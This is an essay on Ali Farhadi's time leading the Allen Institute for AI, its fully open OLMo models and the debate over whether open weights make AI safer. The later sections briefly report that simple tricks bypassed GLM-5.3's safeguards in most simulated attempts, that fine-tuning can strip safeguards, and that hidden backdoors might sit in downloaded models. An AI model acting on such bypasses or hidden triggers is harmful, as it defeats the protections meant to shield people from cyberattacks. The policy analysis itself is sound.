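# Ali Farhadi as chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI and its turn to fully open language models

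## The succession from Etzioni to Farhadi and the priorities Farhadi set

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a nonprofit research laboratory in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Its first chief executive was Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist from the University of Washington, who left the post in September 2022. Ali Farhadi, a computer vision researcher from the same university, became the second in July 2023 and stepped down in March 2026. Peter Clark, who has been at Ai2 since its founding, served as interim chief executive after each of them. Older sources call the institute AI2 or the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A separate Allen Institute, also founded by Paul Allen, studies brains and cells.

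When Farhadi left, the Seattle technology news site GeekWire wrote that his tenure had brought Ai2 growing recognition in open-source AI. Most of that recognition came from language models that Ai2 published together with the data and code behind them. Farhadi argued for this approach often and strongly, but the strategy was only partly his, because Ai2 had announced its open language model before it named him chief executive.

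### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that it learns in training. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and refuse some requests. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

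Developers differ greatly in how much of this they publish. Suppose a user asks a model when a certain bridge opened and gets the wrong year. If the model is closed, she can reach it only through its owner's service and can do little more than rephrase the question and read more answers. If it is an open-weight model, she can download the weights, run the model on her own machine, look at the numbers inside it while it produces the wrong year, and train it further until it gives the right one. But she can't find out where the mistake came from, because the developer hasn't released the training text. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code, evaluations and documentation, so she can search the training text for the bridge, find the web page with the wrong year, and go back through the checkpoints to see when the model picked up the error. With enough computing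 power, she could train the model again without that page.

Ai2 later released a tool for that kind of search, which links a model's output to its training data, according to *Allen Institute for AI*, GeekWire's index of its Ai2 coverage. When Ai2 released its first such model, Ai2's *OLMo* (2024) said researchers could now study, for example, how particular subsets of the training data affect a model's performance.

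The terms for open models are contested. Ai2 calls its own models "truly open". Farhadi usually said "open source" and used the term strictly. He told the Associated Press in February 2025 that open-weight models such as Meta's were "great" but not open source, because open source requires "access to every part of the puzzle". Ai2's family of fully open models is called OLMo, short for Open Language Model, which Ai2 has written as Olmo since the third generation.

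### Ai2 under Etzioni and the search for a successor

Allen recruited Etzioni in 2013, and the two launched the institute the following January. By the time Etzioni announced his departure in 2022, it had more than 200 employees, and its researchers had published close to 700 papers, GeekWire reported. Their work covered natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), computer vision, and common-sense reasoning (using everyday knowledge that people rarely write down). Semantic Scholar, the institute's search engine for scientific papers, had more than 7 million monthly users. The institute's startup incubator had spun out 19 companies in six years, with a combined valuation of $767 million, and typically took a 9% stake in each.

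The estate of Allen, who died in 2018, supplied more than 95% of Ai2's 2022 budget of about $100 million, Etzioni told GeekWire that year. He said the estate had committed to supporting Ai2 in perpetuity. Ai2 and the estate were working out a plan for 2023 to 2033, assuming that the estate's share would rise above $100 million and that Ai2 would also raise more money itself. Ai2 did not say how that planning had ended when it named Farhadi a year later.

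Ai2 also doubted that ever larger neural networks, which OpenAI was betting on, would be enough, a view that has held up poorly. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive on Ai2's board who also worked regularly with OpenAI, described the institute's position in the same GeekWire article: "it's unlikely that scale alone will lead to general artificial intelligence". He thought you could almost put the two organisations at "opposite ends of a philosophical spectrum". Given that outlook, Ai2 was not an obvious place to train a very large language model.

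Etzioni's last day as chief executive was 30 September 2022. He stayed on as a board member, adviser and technical director of the incubator, and Clark ran the institute while the board looked for a successor. The search took nearly a year. Lee took part with two other directors, the University of Washington computer scientist Ed Lazowska and Bill Hilf, the chief executive of Allen's company Vulcan. They cut a list of more than 50 prospects to six finalists, and Farhadi was "our top choice out of this amazing group", Lazowska told GeekWire. Ai2 announced the appointment on 20 June 2023, and Farhadi started on 31 July.

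Farhadi was a professor at the University of Washington when he joined Ai2 in 2015 to start its computer vision team (Ai2, 2023). While at Ai2 he co-founded Xnor.ai, a company that ran AI models on small, low-power devices instead of in data centres. Apple bought it in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, making it one of Ai2's biggest commercial successes, and Farhadi moved to Apple to lead machine learning work. He kept his professorship when he returned to Ai2. The board had chosen a researcher who had also founded and sold a company, and Lee emphasised this combination in a statement praising Farhadi's ability "to channel deep scientific research into product solutions".

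### Who started OLMo

OLMo began without Farhadi. The best account comes from three of the people who built it, speaking on Interconnects, their colleague Nathan Lambert's newsletter and podcast. In the autumn of 2022, some Ai2 researchers were talking to the chipmaker AMD about a collaboration. They sent AMD a modest proposal to train BLOOM, an existing open model, on 300 billion more tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and heard nothing. Then ChatGPT came out, and perhaps a month later AMD came back and wanted to go ahead. Dirk Groeneveld, who led the pre-training, said that by then adding tokens to BLOOM "wasn't that cool anymore", and the group had to find a better project.

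The team dates the project's start to 2 February 2023, when 40 or 50 researchers met for half a day to work out what a language model project at Ai2 might look like. Kyle Lo, who worked on the data, called the effort "extremely bottom up". Everyone had promised other work for that year and did this on the side. Their only computing power for it was 2 million hours of processor time that AMD arranged on LUMI, a new supercomputer in Finland.

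Ai2 announced its plan for an open language model on 11 May 2023, under Clark and almost six weeks before it named Farhadi. The model was to have 70 billion parameters, or weights, a size comparable with the leading models of the time, and to appear in early 2024. In its blog post, Ai2 promised to release the training data and the code that produced it, the training code, the weights, the intermediate checkpoints and the evaluation benchmarks, "with very limited exceptions". The post, which included the heading "A truly open model", already covered everything that Farhadi later meant by openness. Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Noah Smith, whom GeekWire named as project leads that day, were still running the team when GeekWire profiled Hajishirzi in December 2024.

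The work was also well along. Luca Soldaini, the other data lead, recalled on Interconnects that the first version of Dolma, the text collection on which Ai2 pre-trained the first OLMo, was ready around the end of June 2023, a month before Farhadi's first day. On the day of the appointment, board member Lazowska singled out OLMo as a signature project, something "that a university can't do and a company won't do".

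Farhadi put open models ahead of the institute's other work and kept them there. He did not start OLMo, write its promise to publish everything, or choose its leaders. The larger shift, from doubting scale to building a large model, also came before him. The researchers led it, and ChatGPT and AMD contributed. Farhadi could have let the project shrink once the novelty wore off. The plan for a 70-billion-parameter model soon ran into trouble. The first OLMo that Ai2 released had 7 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter run failed early in 2024.

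### What Farhadi changed

Farhadi devoted his first statement as incoming chief executive, in June 2023, to the world's need for "truly open and transparent AI research that is grounded in science", with data, algorithms and models "open and available to all". He named no programmes or cuts in the statement.

He became more specific on 11 October, ten weeks into the job, in a keynote to founders and investors that the venture capital firm Madrona published as a transcript, *IA Summit 2023 Ali Farhadi* (2023). Most of the talk was about work in his own field, on software agents that learn to move around simulated houses and on ways of making a new model by adding and subtracting the weights of old ones. He turned to openness in the last few minutes. He said that a developer who trains a model in private on unknown data and then decides to "toss it over the fence and slap a license to it" had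 not done nearly enough. Outsiders, he argued, needed the training data to study its effect on the model, the training configuration to avoid repeating expensive experiments just to work out what somebody else had done, and evaluation tied in with both. He offered Dolma, a dataset of three trillion tokens of text that Ai2 had just released, as a first step, and said that OLMo would follow soon. A month later Ai2 (2023) told its newsletter readers that openness was "at the core" of Farhadi's vision and quoted him: "We're pushing for a glass box."

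The account of a change in the institute itself came in November 2024, in an interview with Ken Yeung's newsletter The AI Economy. In its first decade, Farhadi said, Ai2 had wanted to prove that it could be one of the best research institutes in AI. Now it had narrowed its focus "so we could do fewer but bigger things". Yeung listed three areas:

- The open AI ecosystem, meaning OLMo and its relatives, such as Molmo, a model that handles images as well as text.
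- Nora, a research assistant for scientists that Ai2 had not yet released. It was to read and summarise the literature, answer questions and run code, with an expansion into fields such as the life sciences planned for 2025.
- Conservation and climate. EarthRanger, software for tracking animals and monitoring land, was in use at 600 sites in 70 countries; Skylight helps to stop illegal fishing; and a third team worked on climate modelling.

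Farhadi's list was shorter and plainer than what Ai2 had presented before, but the areas on it were mostly old. Ai2 (2023) put OLMo at the top of its May 2023 newsletter, above a study of toxic output from ChatGPT, a tool for following citations, an analysis of a Google dataset and a new website for the research visualisation team. That range reflects a laboratory where many groups each follow their own interests. However, the institute's standard description at the foot of the June 2023 press release already included "science, medicine, and conservation", and Semantic Scholar had been serving scientists for years. In the interview as Yeung published it, Farhadi named nothing that Ai2 had stopped doing, which makes "fewer" hard to check. The staff had grown from about 200 when he was appointed to nearly 300. Ai2 released 111 models in 2024 alone (GeekWire, 2025), so "fewer" can hardly have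 referred to models.

The clearest change was in the priority given to language models. In early 2023 they were a side project, run on borrowed machines at an institute best known for other work. By late 2024 they came first, and Farhadi spent most of his public time on them. The priorities also outlasted his tenure. On 1 December 2026, the site menu on Ai2's page for *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, about a research agent, still divided the institute's work into open models, AI for science and AI for the planet, with robotics as the only addition.

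The last shift came in February 2025, when Farhadi said on GeekWire's podcast that Ai2 would keep working on data, pre-training and post-training but also wanted to learn how to "fill in the gap from a model to a solution". Cancer was to be the large test of this effort. He said Ai2 had realised that being open was not enough if people found the models hard to use. It had started releasing public demos, and a week earlier it had released an iPhone app that ran one of its models offline.

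Four American cancer centres had founded the Cancer AI Alliance in October 2024: Fred Hutch in Seattle, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Fred Hutch's *Cancer centers launch Cancer AI Alliance to unlock discoveries* (2024) named Amazon's cloud business AWS, Deloitte, Microsoft and Nvidia as the first funders, and the initial support came to more than $40 million, according to GeekWire. One hospital's records are too few and too particular to train a model that works elsewhere, and hospitals cannot simply pool them because of privacy. The alliance therefore chose federated learning, in which each centre trains the model on its own records and shares what the model has learned without sharing the records. Ai2 (2025) announced in April 2025 that it and Google Cloud were joining with $10 million each. Ai2's contribution equalled a tenth of its 2022 budget. Google was to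 supply the computing infrastructure, and Ai2 was to lead the training of the models.

"We need to learn a lot about this domain," Farhadi said in February, including which problems AI could not solve at all. The work also fits awkwardly with the rest of his programme, which he dealt with by calling the approach "open, yet privacy-protected". A model trained on confidential patient records cannot be fully open by the standard Ai2 set for OLMo, because nobody outside the hospitals may look at the training data. This seems to me a reasonable compromise for cancer research, but it means that the move towards "solutions" did not simply extend the same openness to hospitals.

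### A nonprofit among companies

Farhadi justified Ai2's existence beside OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly by its motives. "We don't have shareholders," he told Yeung, and he said Ai2 had no founders who wanted to "build the next billion dollars" out of a chatbot. It could therefore be careful, he said, and "anti-hype". He also described Ai2 as "sort of a mediator between for-profit, non-profit, public sectors", because it was as capable as the companies but did not have their intentions.

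The description of Ai2 as a mediator seems fairly accurate. In the Cancer AI Alliance, Ai2 trains models for hospitals on a company's infrastructure. In early 2025, its board included the president of a public university, a partner at a venture capital firm, a Microsoft executive and Paul Allen's sister Jody. The board's membership could also be a sign of how close Ai2 was to the companies it contrasted itself with. Ai2 had also needed AMD's help to start OLMo.

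The institute's motives were more mixed than Farhadi suggested. He told Yeung that Paul Allen, at least, had not been after the next billion. Etzioni, who had worked for Allen, remembered him as wanting startups as well as papers and judging them commercially. He imagined Allen saying, "Show me the numbers." Farhadi's own company was the incubator's favourite example. None of this makes the models less open, and Ai2 did give them away. But the institute Etzioni handed over was proud of its commercial arm, which is missing from Farhadi's three areas of focus.

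In February 2025, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a cheap and capable open-weight model, GeekWire asked Farhadi why there had been no "Ai2 moment." "We're not selling anything," he answered, and Ai2 had no market value to raise. "The moment that we're after is when a problem is solved." Solving a problem is a harder standard than downloads or benchmark scores, and Ai2 had not met it in cancer research by the time he left. In March 2026, according to Fred Hutch (2026), the alliance had spent a year building its platform and was trying it out on eight projects, with an Ai2 tool that turns researchers' plain-language questions into code. The researchers were still testing whether the platform or the tool sped up their work.

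## Farhadi's argument that open models are safer and better for science

Farhadi set out his case for openness most fully in a written statement to the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three other senators were holding a series of meetings on AI policy called the AI Insight Forums. The seventh, on 29 November 2023, covered transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright. Schumer said in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) that the organisers combined these topics in one three-hour session because they were so intertwined. Axios' *Next Senate AI forum will focus on IP and copyright* (2023) listed Farhadi as a speaker alongside a musician and representatives of a news publishers' association, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AI company Stability AI.

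### The Senate statement

Farhadi described open and closed models as lying on a spectrum and reserved the word "open" for models released in full, including their training data. He defined "closed" to include any model whose developer withholds information that outsiders need to understand how it was made or how it works. Under that definition, Meta's open-weight models were also closed.

Farhadi disputed the belief that closed models are inherently safer, which he said is often why people favour them. "Closed and safe are not synonyms", he said. He argued that research into trust, safety and explainability depends on transparency, which requires a developer to disclose the training process and all the components, and outsiders to be able to evaluate the model scientifically. Without that access, he said, researchers were "operating in the dark".

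Farhadi argued that openness is the way to get safe models. This is a much bigger claim than his slogan, which literally means only that keeping a model secret isn't enough to make it safe, and hardly anyone disputes that. His examples came from Ai2's own work. ELMo was a 2018 language model whose published recipe other researchers improved on. CORD-19 was a machine-readable collection of coronavirus papers that Ai2 built in early 2020 at the White House's direction, and many groups used it to build tools. What's In My Big Data was a platform for examining the huge text collections that language models learn from. These examples are good evidence that openness speeds up research, but none is a case where openness stopped a model from doing harm. The data platform comes close, since developers can only remove bad training text once somebody has found it.

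Explainability research tries to work out why a model produces a particular output. Farhadi called regulating explainability premature because nobody could yet say why AI systems make certain decisions, and he offered Ai2's help in steering Congress away from "unachievable mandates". He had a point, because a law requiring a bank to give the true internal reason for a language model's answer would have demanded something no developer could supply. But his objection doesn't apply to rules about disclosure or testing, which developers could already follow. By his own account the science needed disclosure, yet he asked the senators to reward openness rather than require it.

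On copyright, Farhadi sided with developers. He wrote that training on copyrighted works was "at minimum, fair use", the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and that courts should look for infringement only in a system's output. He argued that training data is valuable for its volume and diversity, not its creative expression, and that the most capable models need billions of items, which developers can gather only by scraping the web and digitising media. He added that the filtered and transformed dataset does not compete with the originals for human readers. That may be true of the dataset, but a newspaper has more to fear from a chatbot that answers its readers' questions, and Farhadi conceded that training on copyrighted data might lead to infringing output. Schumer drew a different conclusion from the afternoon, saying in *Senator Schumer Closing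 Statement* (2023) that lawmakers had to create and enforce protections for creators, which might include transparency about the data in AI systems.

Farhadi wanted that transparency too, but he wrote that openness is a legal risk without a safe harbour in the law. Developers who publish their training data show every author what to complain about, which makes them much easier to accuse than developers who hide it. This is probably the most useful point in the statement, and it applied to Ai2 more than to almost any other developer. In Matt O'Brien's *AI nonprofit CEO says 'closed nature' of most artificial intelligence research hinders innovation* (2025), the Associated Press interview, Farhadi guessed at why companies that call their models open still withhold the data. He said that some of it contains "questionable material" and that the data is also "the most sacred part" of what they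 own. So he thinks the data is very valuable as a whole but that any single article in it is worth very little, which the article's author may not find persuasive.

The statement ended with three recommendations:

- Congress should invest in public computing power, data and "most importantly evaluation". Farhadi welcomed the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme to give researchers such access, but thought the country was spending too little to close the gap between research and industry.
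- It should give developers incentives to build open and safe models, including "reasonable protections" for those who do.
- It should promote AI literacy among the public and train the next generation of researchers.

As a nonprofit that trains open models, Ai2 stood to gain directly from the first two.

Farhadi also defended Ai2's own ImpACT licence. He wrote that, where possible, Ai2 released its open models and datasets under this licence, which restricts how people may use them and sets users' rights and duties according to a risk assessment. A year later he told The AI Economy that saying "do not misuse it in the following ways" would not make a model any safer. He was talking about policy, but the licence's use restrictions amount to much the same instruction.

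### Trust, regulation and AGI

Farhadi promised a "glass box" in the New York Times in October 2023, but only as a starting point for researchers trying to understand a model. Once developers "open up the whole thing", he said in the passage that Ai2 quoted in its newsletter, people could discuss a model's behaviour and "explain partly what's happening inside".

At a conference in June 2024, Farhadi said the industry had broken the public's trust by deploying AI "prematurely at scale", according to Axios' *Allen Institute CEO*. He argued that companies could not regain that trust until they understood how their models arrive at a particular output, which in his view required giving researchers all the data. He then asked the audience to imagine a "hypothetical threat" appearing when AI is already everywhere, and to choose between a world where "only a handful of people can fix it" and one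 with "millions of experts who can jump on the call".

In November 2024 he told The AI Economy that safety, bias and ethical use were "technical problems more than policy or regulation problems". He said developers lacked "parametric control" over what their models produce, by which he seems to have meant a reliable way to find something in a model and correct it. Once such methods exist, he said, "it becomes the job of a policy maker". He was "not anti-policy" and thought there should be regulations, but said the wrong policy would be "way worse than not having a policy". But companies were not waiting for these methods before deploying models, as he had complained in June, and a rule against deploying too early would not have depended on parametric control.

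Farhadi was also impatient with talk of danger. He said companies had first claimed that only a few of them could afford to build large language models, and when that turned out to be false, they claimed the models were too dangerous for anyone else to handle. He blamed a "hype-making machine" for such talk and thought that closing AI further would be the most dangerous course. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, "marketing jargon" that "doesn't make any technical sense", and joked that any student of his who used the acronym would graduate six months late.

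AGI is a loose term, but the forecast Farhadi attached to it has held up less well. He expected a single general model to be right 80 to 85 percent of the time, which would be fine for a demonstration but useless as a product, and he expected a "ginormous ocean" of specialised models instead. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that by November 2026 Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using general open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. Farhadi was more accurate about specialisation, since companies choose these models partly because they are easy to customise.

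### Testing the safety argument

Farhadi didn't write his safety argument out in steps. Put together from the statement and the interviews, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can make a model safe without understanding why it behaves as it does.
2. To study that, researchers need the training data, the weights and the other parts of a full release.
3. A large community of researchers will find and fix more problems than one company's staff.
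4. Developers should therefore release the whole model to everyone.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions, that fixes reach the copies people are using and that the people who repair the model do more good than others do harm with the same files.

Understanding a model helps prevent some harms more than others. If a model invents a drug dose or treats two job applicants differently, finding the cause in the training data is real progress. Stopping deliberate misuse depends less on that understanding. A company that runs its model as a service can watch for customers who want help breaking into computers and cut them off without knowing why the model is good at it. People can sometimes trick closed models past such controls, but NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report on open weights, found that the same defences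 do not work reliably once anyone can download the model.

Farhadi's argument was strongest on the need for open training data. In Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), twenty-one researchers likewise told NTIA that weights alone are not enough for some safety research, and that work on bias and toxicity also needs training data and checkpoints. Senator Tom Cotton unintentionally gave another example in a July 2026 letter covered by Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He wrote that Chinese open-weight models might contain backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, and that auditing them gives only "limited assurances". With the training data, auditors could at least search for the text that planted the backdoor, although a dataset like Dolma has three trillion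 tokens to search. However, Farhadi overstated his case when he told the Senate that explainability research "cannot make progress" with closed models, because the companies' own researchers have full access to them.

The argument that open models are safer because more people can examine them is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure. NTIA agreed that open weights let universities, nonprofits and individuals without models of their own take part in safety research. That is a real gain, but most people who can download a model will never examine it.

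The argument is weakest where it moves from inspection to release, because a developer can allow inspection without releasing the model publicly. It could give the weights, data and checkpoints only to vetted researchers, an option NTIA described alongside staged release. The usual reply is that the developer then chooses its own inspectors. The Stanford HAI comment argued that broader scrutiny reveals concerns that developers miss. A vetted researcher also can't release a modified model for others to build on, and Farhadi told O'Brien that the freedom to do so was the core of open source. These are good reasons to publish everything, but the freedom to share modified models has to do with innovation. For safety alone, vetted access would provide much of the benefit, provided that someone other than the developer did the vetting.

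Farhadi's millions of experts could fix a flaw in an open model, but they could not make criminals use the corrected version. Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain wording gets a popular model to write working ransomware. The developer of a closed model can change its service that evening for every customer. The developer of an open model can also publish a corrected version, and honest users will install it, but the ransomware author will keep the old one. NTIA wrote that developers "cannot rescind access to the weights", and that taking a model off a download site does little once people have copies to share. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by further training, and licence restrictions are hard to enforce.

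### The 2024 consultation on open weights

In February 2024, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on these questions and received 332. The comments were for a report President Biden had ordered on "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could seriously help with things like weapons or cyberattacks, and on the effects of letting anyone download their weights.

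Critics of open release wanted limits set before a model caused harm. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to get better at forecasting when highly capable AI would arrive, and to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The case for acting early is that a government can't take back a released model after it has helped someone do serious damage.

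In their comment, the Stanford HAI researchers replied that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that of closed models and older tools such as search engines. They said that anyone who claims open models are dangerous should name the threat, describe the existing attacks and defences, show evidence of added risk, ask whether defences will adapt, and state the remaining uncertainty. They applied this test to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation, biosecurity and hacking, and found the evidence unpersuasive for all but sexual abuse imagery of children, where open models had clearly made things worse. Their own preliminary assessment also found considerable added risk for sexual images of adults made without consent. They judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because AI also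 helps the defenders.

In July 2024 NTIA adopted the marginal-risk test and concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended monitoring, including measuring how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Developers of open models could continue as before, which suited Ai2, but the agency had not endorsed Farhadi's view that openness makes AI safer. It also acknowledged a flaw in its own approach, since evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear "only after" a model with the dangerous ability had been released.

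Its report hardly concerned Ai2's models at the time, because the presidential order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters and the first OLMo was much smaller.

### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to catch up and wanted to give defenders a head start, so it let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their software. They found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

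The head start lasted about five months. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and found that it too could build complete attacks on its own. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, but they failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that comparison, but others also found the model unusually capable. The US government's AI testing centre had already judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

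For the most capable models, the threat that Farhadi called hypothetical in 2024 is now concrete, and the marginal risk that the Stanford HAI signatories then judged low no longer looks low. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and remove whatever safeguards it has. NTIA was also right to worry about timing, since the tests came after the release. The Mythos Preview programme also counts against Farhadi, because a limited group of defenders found thousands of flaws while attackers had no access to the model. He could fairly answer that small software projects outside that group got no such help, and Fasano and colleagues noted that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

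None of this makes Ai2's releases dangerous. If anything, the marginal-risk test now favours them, because a much weaker model adds next to nothing to a hacker's options once GLM-5.3 is freely available. Farhadi's scientific claims fit such weaker models well. Researchers don't need the most powerful model to trace errors to training data, repeat an experiment or check whether a model has seen the test questions. It is less certain that their findings carry over to the strongest closed models. Farhadi's statement that "closed and safe are not synonyms" is true at any level of capability. But he was talking about AI as a whole, including the most capable models, when he described millions of experts fixing a threat, dismissed talk of danger as hype and warned that closing AI was the most dangerous course. The evidence of 2026 is mostly against him on those broader claims. He gave no level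 of capability above which a developer should hold a model back.

### Openness as an American advantage

Farhadi also argued that openness served the American national interest. "The biggest threat to AI innovation is the closed nature of the practice," he told O'Brien in February 2025. That month he said on GeekWire's podcast that the United States had "only one way" to keep its edge, which was to promote open approaches. He argued that any country would move more slowly without a "communal, global" effort, however much money it invested. He took DeepSeek's success as proof that open source would win.

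DeepSeek had built on methods that Ai2 published, and Ai2 was learning from DeepSeek in return. This exchange was good for the field, but open research speeds up everyone who reads it, so it does not explain why the United States in particular would come out ahead.

People worried about China have since made a better case for American open models. In March 2026 the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, argued in *Two Loops* that cheap open models help China spread AI through its factories and collect real-world data that improves the models further. In August the think tank CNAS (2026) warned that Chinese models were displacing America's own open-source developers. By September a bill to promote American open models was moving through Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

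On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at that price. They compared this trend to the adoption of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace, but thought models would be harder to remove because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also cited an attacker's breach of several large South Korean banks that autumn, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

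The chairmen's finding that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of closed American models and copy their abilities supports Farhadi's argument, because keeping the models closed had not prevented the copying. The chairmen also wanted an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, Smalley reported. But the abilities worth copying came from closed laboratories, which makes "only one way" hard to defend. An open-weight initiative would also fall short of what Farhadi meant by open, which included publishing the training data. A delivery company can run a model in its app without seeing that data, so the commercial case for American open models does not require publishing it.

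## What Ai2 released and how the models performed

A company that only wants to run a model has little use for most of what Ai2 published on 1 February 2024. The first OLMo release contained the weights of four models with 7 billion parameters and one with 1 billion, along with nearly everything that had gone into making them. Ai2 listed the pieces in its announcement, and Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, gave the details:

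- **Dolma, the pre-training text.** Ai2 usually gives its size as three trillion tokens, while Groeneveld and colleagues count 2.7 trillion. About 2.2 trillion come from web pages, 342 billion from computer code, 80 billion from Reddit and 57 billion from scientific papers, with a little from books and Wikipedia. Ai2 kept the sources separate, so a researcher can leave out Reddit, train a small model on the rest and see what changes.
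- **Training code.** With this she can repeat the training or change one choice in it. Ai2 ran it on AMD chips in Finland and on Nvidia chips elsewhere, and the two models performed almost identically.
- **Logs.** These show how the error fell during training and where it jumped, which helps others to avoid the same trouble. The announcement also listed the full logs as "coming soon".
- **More than 500 checkpoints for each base model.** A researcher can use them to find out when a model picked up some ability, or start her own experiment from the middle of training.
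- **Evaluation tools.** Catwalk runs standard tests. Paloma measures how well a model predicts text from 585 domains, from the New York Times to a Reddit forum on depression.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model averaged 69.3 on eight tests of common sense and basic knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 scored 70.5 at the same size, and Pythia, one of the most open earlier models, scored 63.0. So in early 2024 Ai2 had nearly closed the gap between the open models that scientists could study properly and the ones people wanted to use. OLMo was further behind Llama 2 on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects.

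### Finding a test question in the training data

When a model correctly answers a hard maths problem from a public test, a researcher may want to know whether it solved the problem or had seen the answer. With only the weights, she can give the model the first half of the question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. If it does, it has probably seen the question, but she learns very little if it doesn't, because a model can benefit from text it can't recite.

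With Dolma, she can search the training text for the question. Suppose she finds it on a homework site with the answer. Ai2 released enough information to reconstruct the training order, so she can work out the step at which the page appeared, for example step 250,400. Ai2 saved the model every 1,000 steps, so she compares the checkpoints from steps 250,000 and 251,000. If only the second answers the question correctly, and it does no better than the first on similar questions, the model probably memorized the answer. Each step covers about 4 million tokens, which puts the checkpoints 4 billion tokens apart, so to be surer she could resume training from the first one without the page. A search for the exact wording would also miss a paraphrase or a translation.

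Ai2 did some of this checking itself. It removed every training document that shared a paragraph with Paloma, because a model that has already read the test text will seem to predict language better than it does. Writing in Interconnects on launch day, Nathan Lambert suggested another use, an experiment that nobody outside Meta could do on Llama. Ai2 could add Books3, a collection of copyrighted books at the centre of several lawsuits, to the training text and publish the resulting scores but not the model. This would give courts and authors some idea of what the books were worth to developers.

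### From ImpACT to Apache 2.0

Two months after Farhadi defended the ImpACT licence and its use restrictions to the Senate, Ai2 released OLMo's weights, checkpoints and code under Apache 2.0, a software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work for any purpose. Dolma stayed under ImpACT at first, Interconnects reported, and a reader commented that getting the data required agreeing to a form. In the paper that followed, Groeneveld and colleagues included the datasets in what Ai2 had released "with a permissive license". ImpACT isn't permissive, so Ai2 seems to have relaxed the terms for the data as well. Olmo 3 came out under Apache 2.0 like its predecessors, according to VentureBeat.

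Dropping the restrictions left Ai2 with no legal hold over what anyone does with OLMo, beyond the law that applies to everybody.

### Tülu 3 and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

For Tülu 3, released in November 2024, Ai2 did only the post-training, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 models and trying to improve on Meta's own post-training. Ai2 published its data, code and recipe, and *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) calls the result "fully-open". It did not meet the standard Ai2 set for OLMo, however, because Meta had not released its pre-training data.

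The recipe had three training stages. The model first imitated good answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through what the paper named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers had usually trained a second model to predict which answers people would like and used its scores as the reward. Ai2 replaced that second model with a simple check:

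1. Take a question with a known answer. A ferry makes 6 trips a day with 45 passengers on each; how many passengers does it carry in 3 days? The answer is 810.
2. Let the model write out its working and a final answer.
3. Have a short program pick out the final number and compare it with 810.
4. Give a reward of 10 if they match and 0 if they don't.
5. Subtract a small penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before this stage, so that it doesn't forget how to write normally.
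6. Adjust the weights to make answers that beat expectations more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model gets such questions right about half the time, so the expected reward is 5. The model answers 810. Its drift measures 4, and at the rate of 0.05 that Ai2 used for its smallest model, the penalty is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The reward is 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, which is 4.8 more than expected, so the training program makes that working more likely. On another try, the model leaves out the three days and answers 270. With the same drift, the reward is −0.2, which is 5.2 less than expected, so the program makes that working less likely.

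Ai2 used about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions that a program could check, such as a limit on length. The method improved the skills it targeted but little else. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on grade-school maths, but its average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and the 70-billion-parameter model's average barely changed. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, gained more, rising from 59.9 to 67.3 on harder maths.

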